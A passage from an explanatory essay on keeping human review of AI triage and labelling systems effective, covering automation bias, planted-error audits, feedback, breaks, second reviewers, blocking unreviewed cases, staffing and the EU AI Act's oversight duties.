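These samples are big enough to find an error, but too small to show that checking has declined. In the office with 1,000 labels a day, reviewers who open every case leave 0.4% of labels wrong, and reviewers who open half leave 1.2% wrong. An auditor who made no mistakes and scored 149 cases would find no errors 55% of the time if reviewers opened every case, and 17% of the time if they opened half. With 1,000 cases, the auditor would expect to find about four errors if reviewers opened every case and about 12 if they opened half. That difference is more useful, but the audit would take 50 hours at three minutes a case.

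A hundred planted errors would show the same decline much more clearly, because reviewers would catch about 80 with full checking and about 40 with half as much checking. An audit is better for estimating how often real labels are wrong and for finding kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Feedback helps reviewers who don't know what they are missing. At the dispatch centre described earlier, compliance with the script rose by 20 percentage points after feedback began, which is an unusually large increase. Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues (2012), in *Audit and feedback*, reviewed 140 trials with health professionals and found a median improvement of 4.3 percentage points in how often they followed recommended practice. Feedback tended to help more where performance had started out poor.

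Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring reviewers continuously, for example by tracking whether they disagree with an agent less often over time. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking better. The measure is also as ambiguous as any other override rate.

### Breaks, manual periods and second reviewers

Airports also limit how long screeners search X-ray images at a stretch. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union also limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study where screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when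 workload was high. It was unclear at the time how performance would change over a full hour. These times may not apply to triage, which varies more than baggage screening, and a nurse who hands over every 20 minutes has to brief someone else each time.

Limiting reviewers' workload may also make them less likely to defer to software. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure shifted participants' judgements further towards the AI's advice. More experienced participants relied on the advice less, but they may also have underused it when it was accurate.

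Some direct experimental evidence supports switching the automation off for a while. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine. Partway through, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes, and they caught more of the automation's failures after it came back on. The experiment lasted three half-hour sessions, so it can't show how often a hospital would need to repeat the manual period.

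Manual periods could also preserve the skill that the Polish endoscopists may have lost. But patients who arrive during those periods go without a useful tool. If the tool in the three American emergency departments did help nurses to recognise critically ill patients, some patients would wait longer during every manual shift.

Some other proposals have less evidence behind them. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends rotating reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes, and periodically bringing in outside experts. The article reports no tests of these ideas. Outside experts may well notice what colleagues have stopped seeing, but they will also know less about local cases.

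Adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of wrong labels caught, because each reviewer may rely on the other. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 40% of the wrong labels. Two reviewers who each worked that hard, and independently, would together catch 64%. If each opened only half as many cases because a colleague was checking too, each would catch 20% and together they would catch 36%, less than one reviewer alone.

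Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because crew members relied on each other, but it gives little reason to add a second person who sees the same screen. Reviewers would find it harder to rely on each other if the second scored the case separately, without knowing the first's decision.

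### When nobody does the review

None of these remedies helps much if reviewers aren't reviewing the cases. Planted errors would reveal that they aren't, but asking a consultant to decide on a priority before he sees the GP's won't help if he never opens the referral letters. The organisation needs to stop unreviewed cases from passing as reviewed, and it needs enough people to review them.

The simplest fix for the first problem is to mark every label as "confirmed" or "not reviewed" and publish a weekly count of the unreviewed ones. At the Southern Trust, such a count would have shown the backlog growing. It is easy to add because the software only has to record who confirmed each label and when. But it doesn't give reviewers more time, and managers can ignore it.

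Blocking, a stronger method, keeps each case out of the queue until someone has reviewed it, so a missing reviewer causes an immediate and visible problem. When reviewers are scarce, it makes patients wait longer. Suppose 100 referrals arrive each day, reviewers can handle 80, and 3% of labels are wrong. Without blocking, 20 referrals a day go through unreviewed, and on average 0.6 of those labels are wrong. With blocking, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 30 working days, 600 referrals are waiting, and a new patient waits seven and a half working days to join the queue.

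Blocking also gives reviewers a reason to rush. If they have time to review 80 of 100 referrals at six minutes each, they could clear all 100 by spending 4.8 minutes on each, which might do little harm. If they have time for only 20, they would have to cut each review to 72 seconds. The service's records would then look better because every referral had been reviewed, but the reviews would be too quick to be useful, like the signatures at Cigna.

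A time limit avoids the worst delays. If no one reviews a case within, say, two days, it joins the queue visibly marked "not reviewed". If the urgent cases are already moving through the queue, reviewers could also start with the cases labelled least urgent, since those patients have the most to lose from under-triage.

Only staffing solves a shortage of reviewers. Reviewing 1,000 labels a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, or five people reviewing for seven hours each. An office with two such people can review 420 labels a day, so if its procedure requires 1,000, staff will break it every day. Its managers can hire three more reviewers, reduce the number of cases, or write a procedure that requires only 420 well-chosen reviews.

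Reviewing everything can also take more time than the AI saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school gave American Banker the hypothetical example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which people then spend 11 hours verifying. He pointed out that companies have a commercial reason to report only the three minutes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage emergency patients. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and until 2 August 2028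 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as some medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

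Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this arrangement in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Providers may treat a warning in the instructions as enough to meet the duty. They also can't control many of the causes of automation bias, such as a nurse's caseload and fatigue, which depend on the hospital. Yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

Teaching reviewers about automation bias may help with only part of the problem. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, this training made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the automation had failed to flag. A triage nurse with this training might reject a wrong triage level more often and still miss a deteriorating patient because no alert appeared.

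The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad decision seldom proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the software. Repeating the process as an experiment would be expensive, and people may disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records for signs such as decisions made too quickly.

Laux and Ruschemeier also give reasons for the law's caution. Researchers don't fully understand what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI, or how it interacts with the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms. A provider who feared a fine might design a system that encourages people to reject good advice. Testing every oversight arrangement would be costly, and lawmakers probably don't want to require it. They propose instead that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current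 state of research, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does.

They nevertheless argue that Article 14 already requires more than a warning, because oversight must be effective. They say this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures work.

The cost of testing is a weaker objection for triage than for some other uses. Planting errors would produce many decisions with a known right answer, which would make proof easier. A panel of clinicians can usually agree that a particular patient shouldn't wait, whereas people may disagree about what counts as a fair shortlist for a job. An ambulance service that can't safely plant errors in live calls could use actors, as the Swedish researchers did. The results would show whether staff catch errors, and a regulator could ask for them without first working out why people rely on software.

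Another route is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier point to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA credit scores. The court looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even though a person formally had the power to decide. If staff change fewer than 1% of labels, their office might find it hard to show that they make the decisions, even if all of them have been trained to recognise automation bias.
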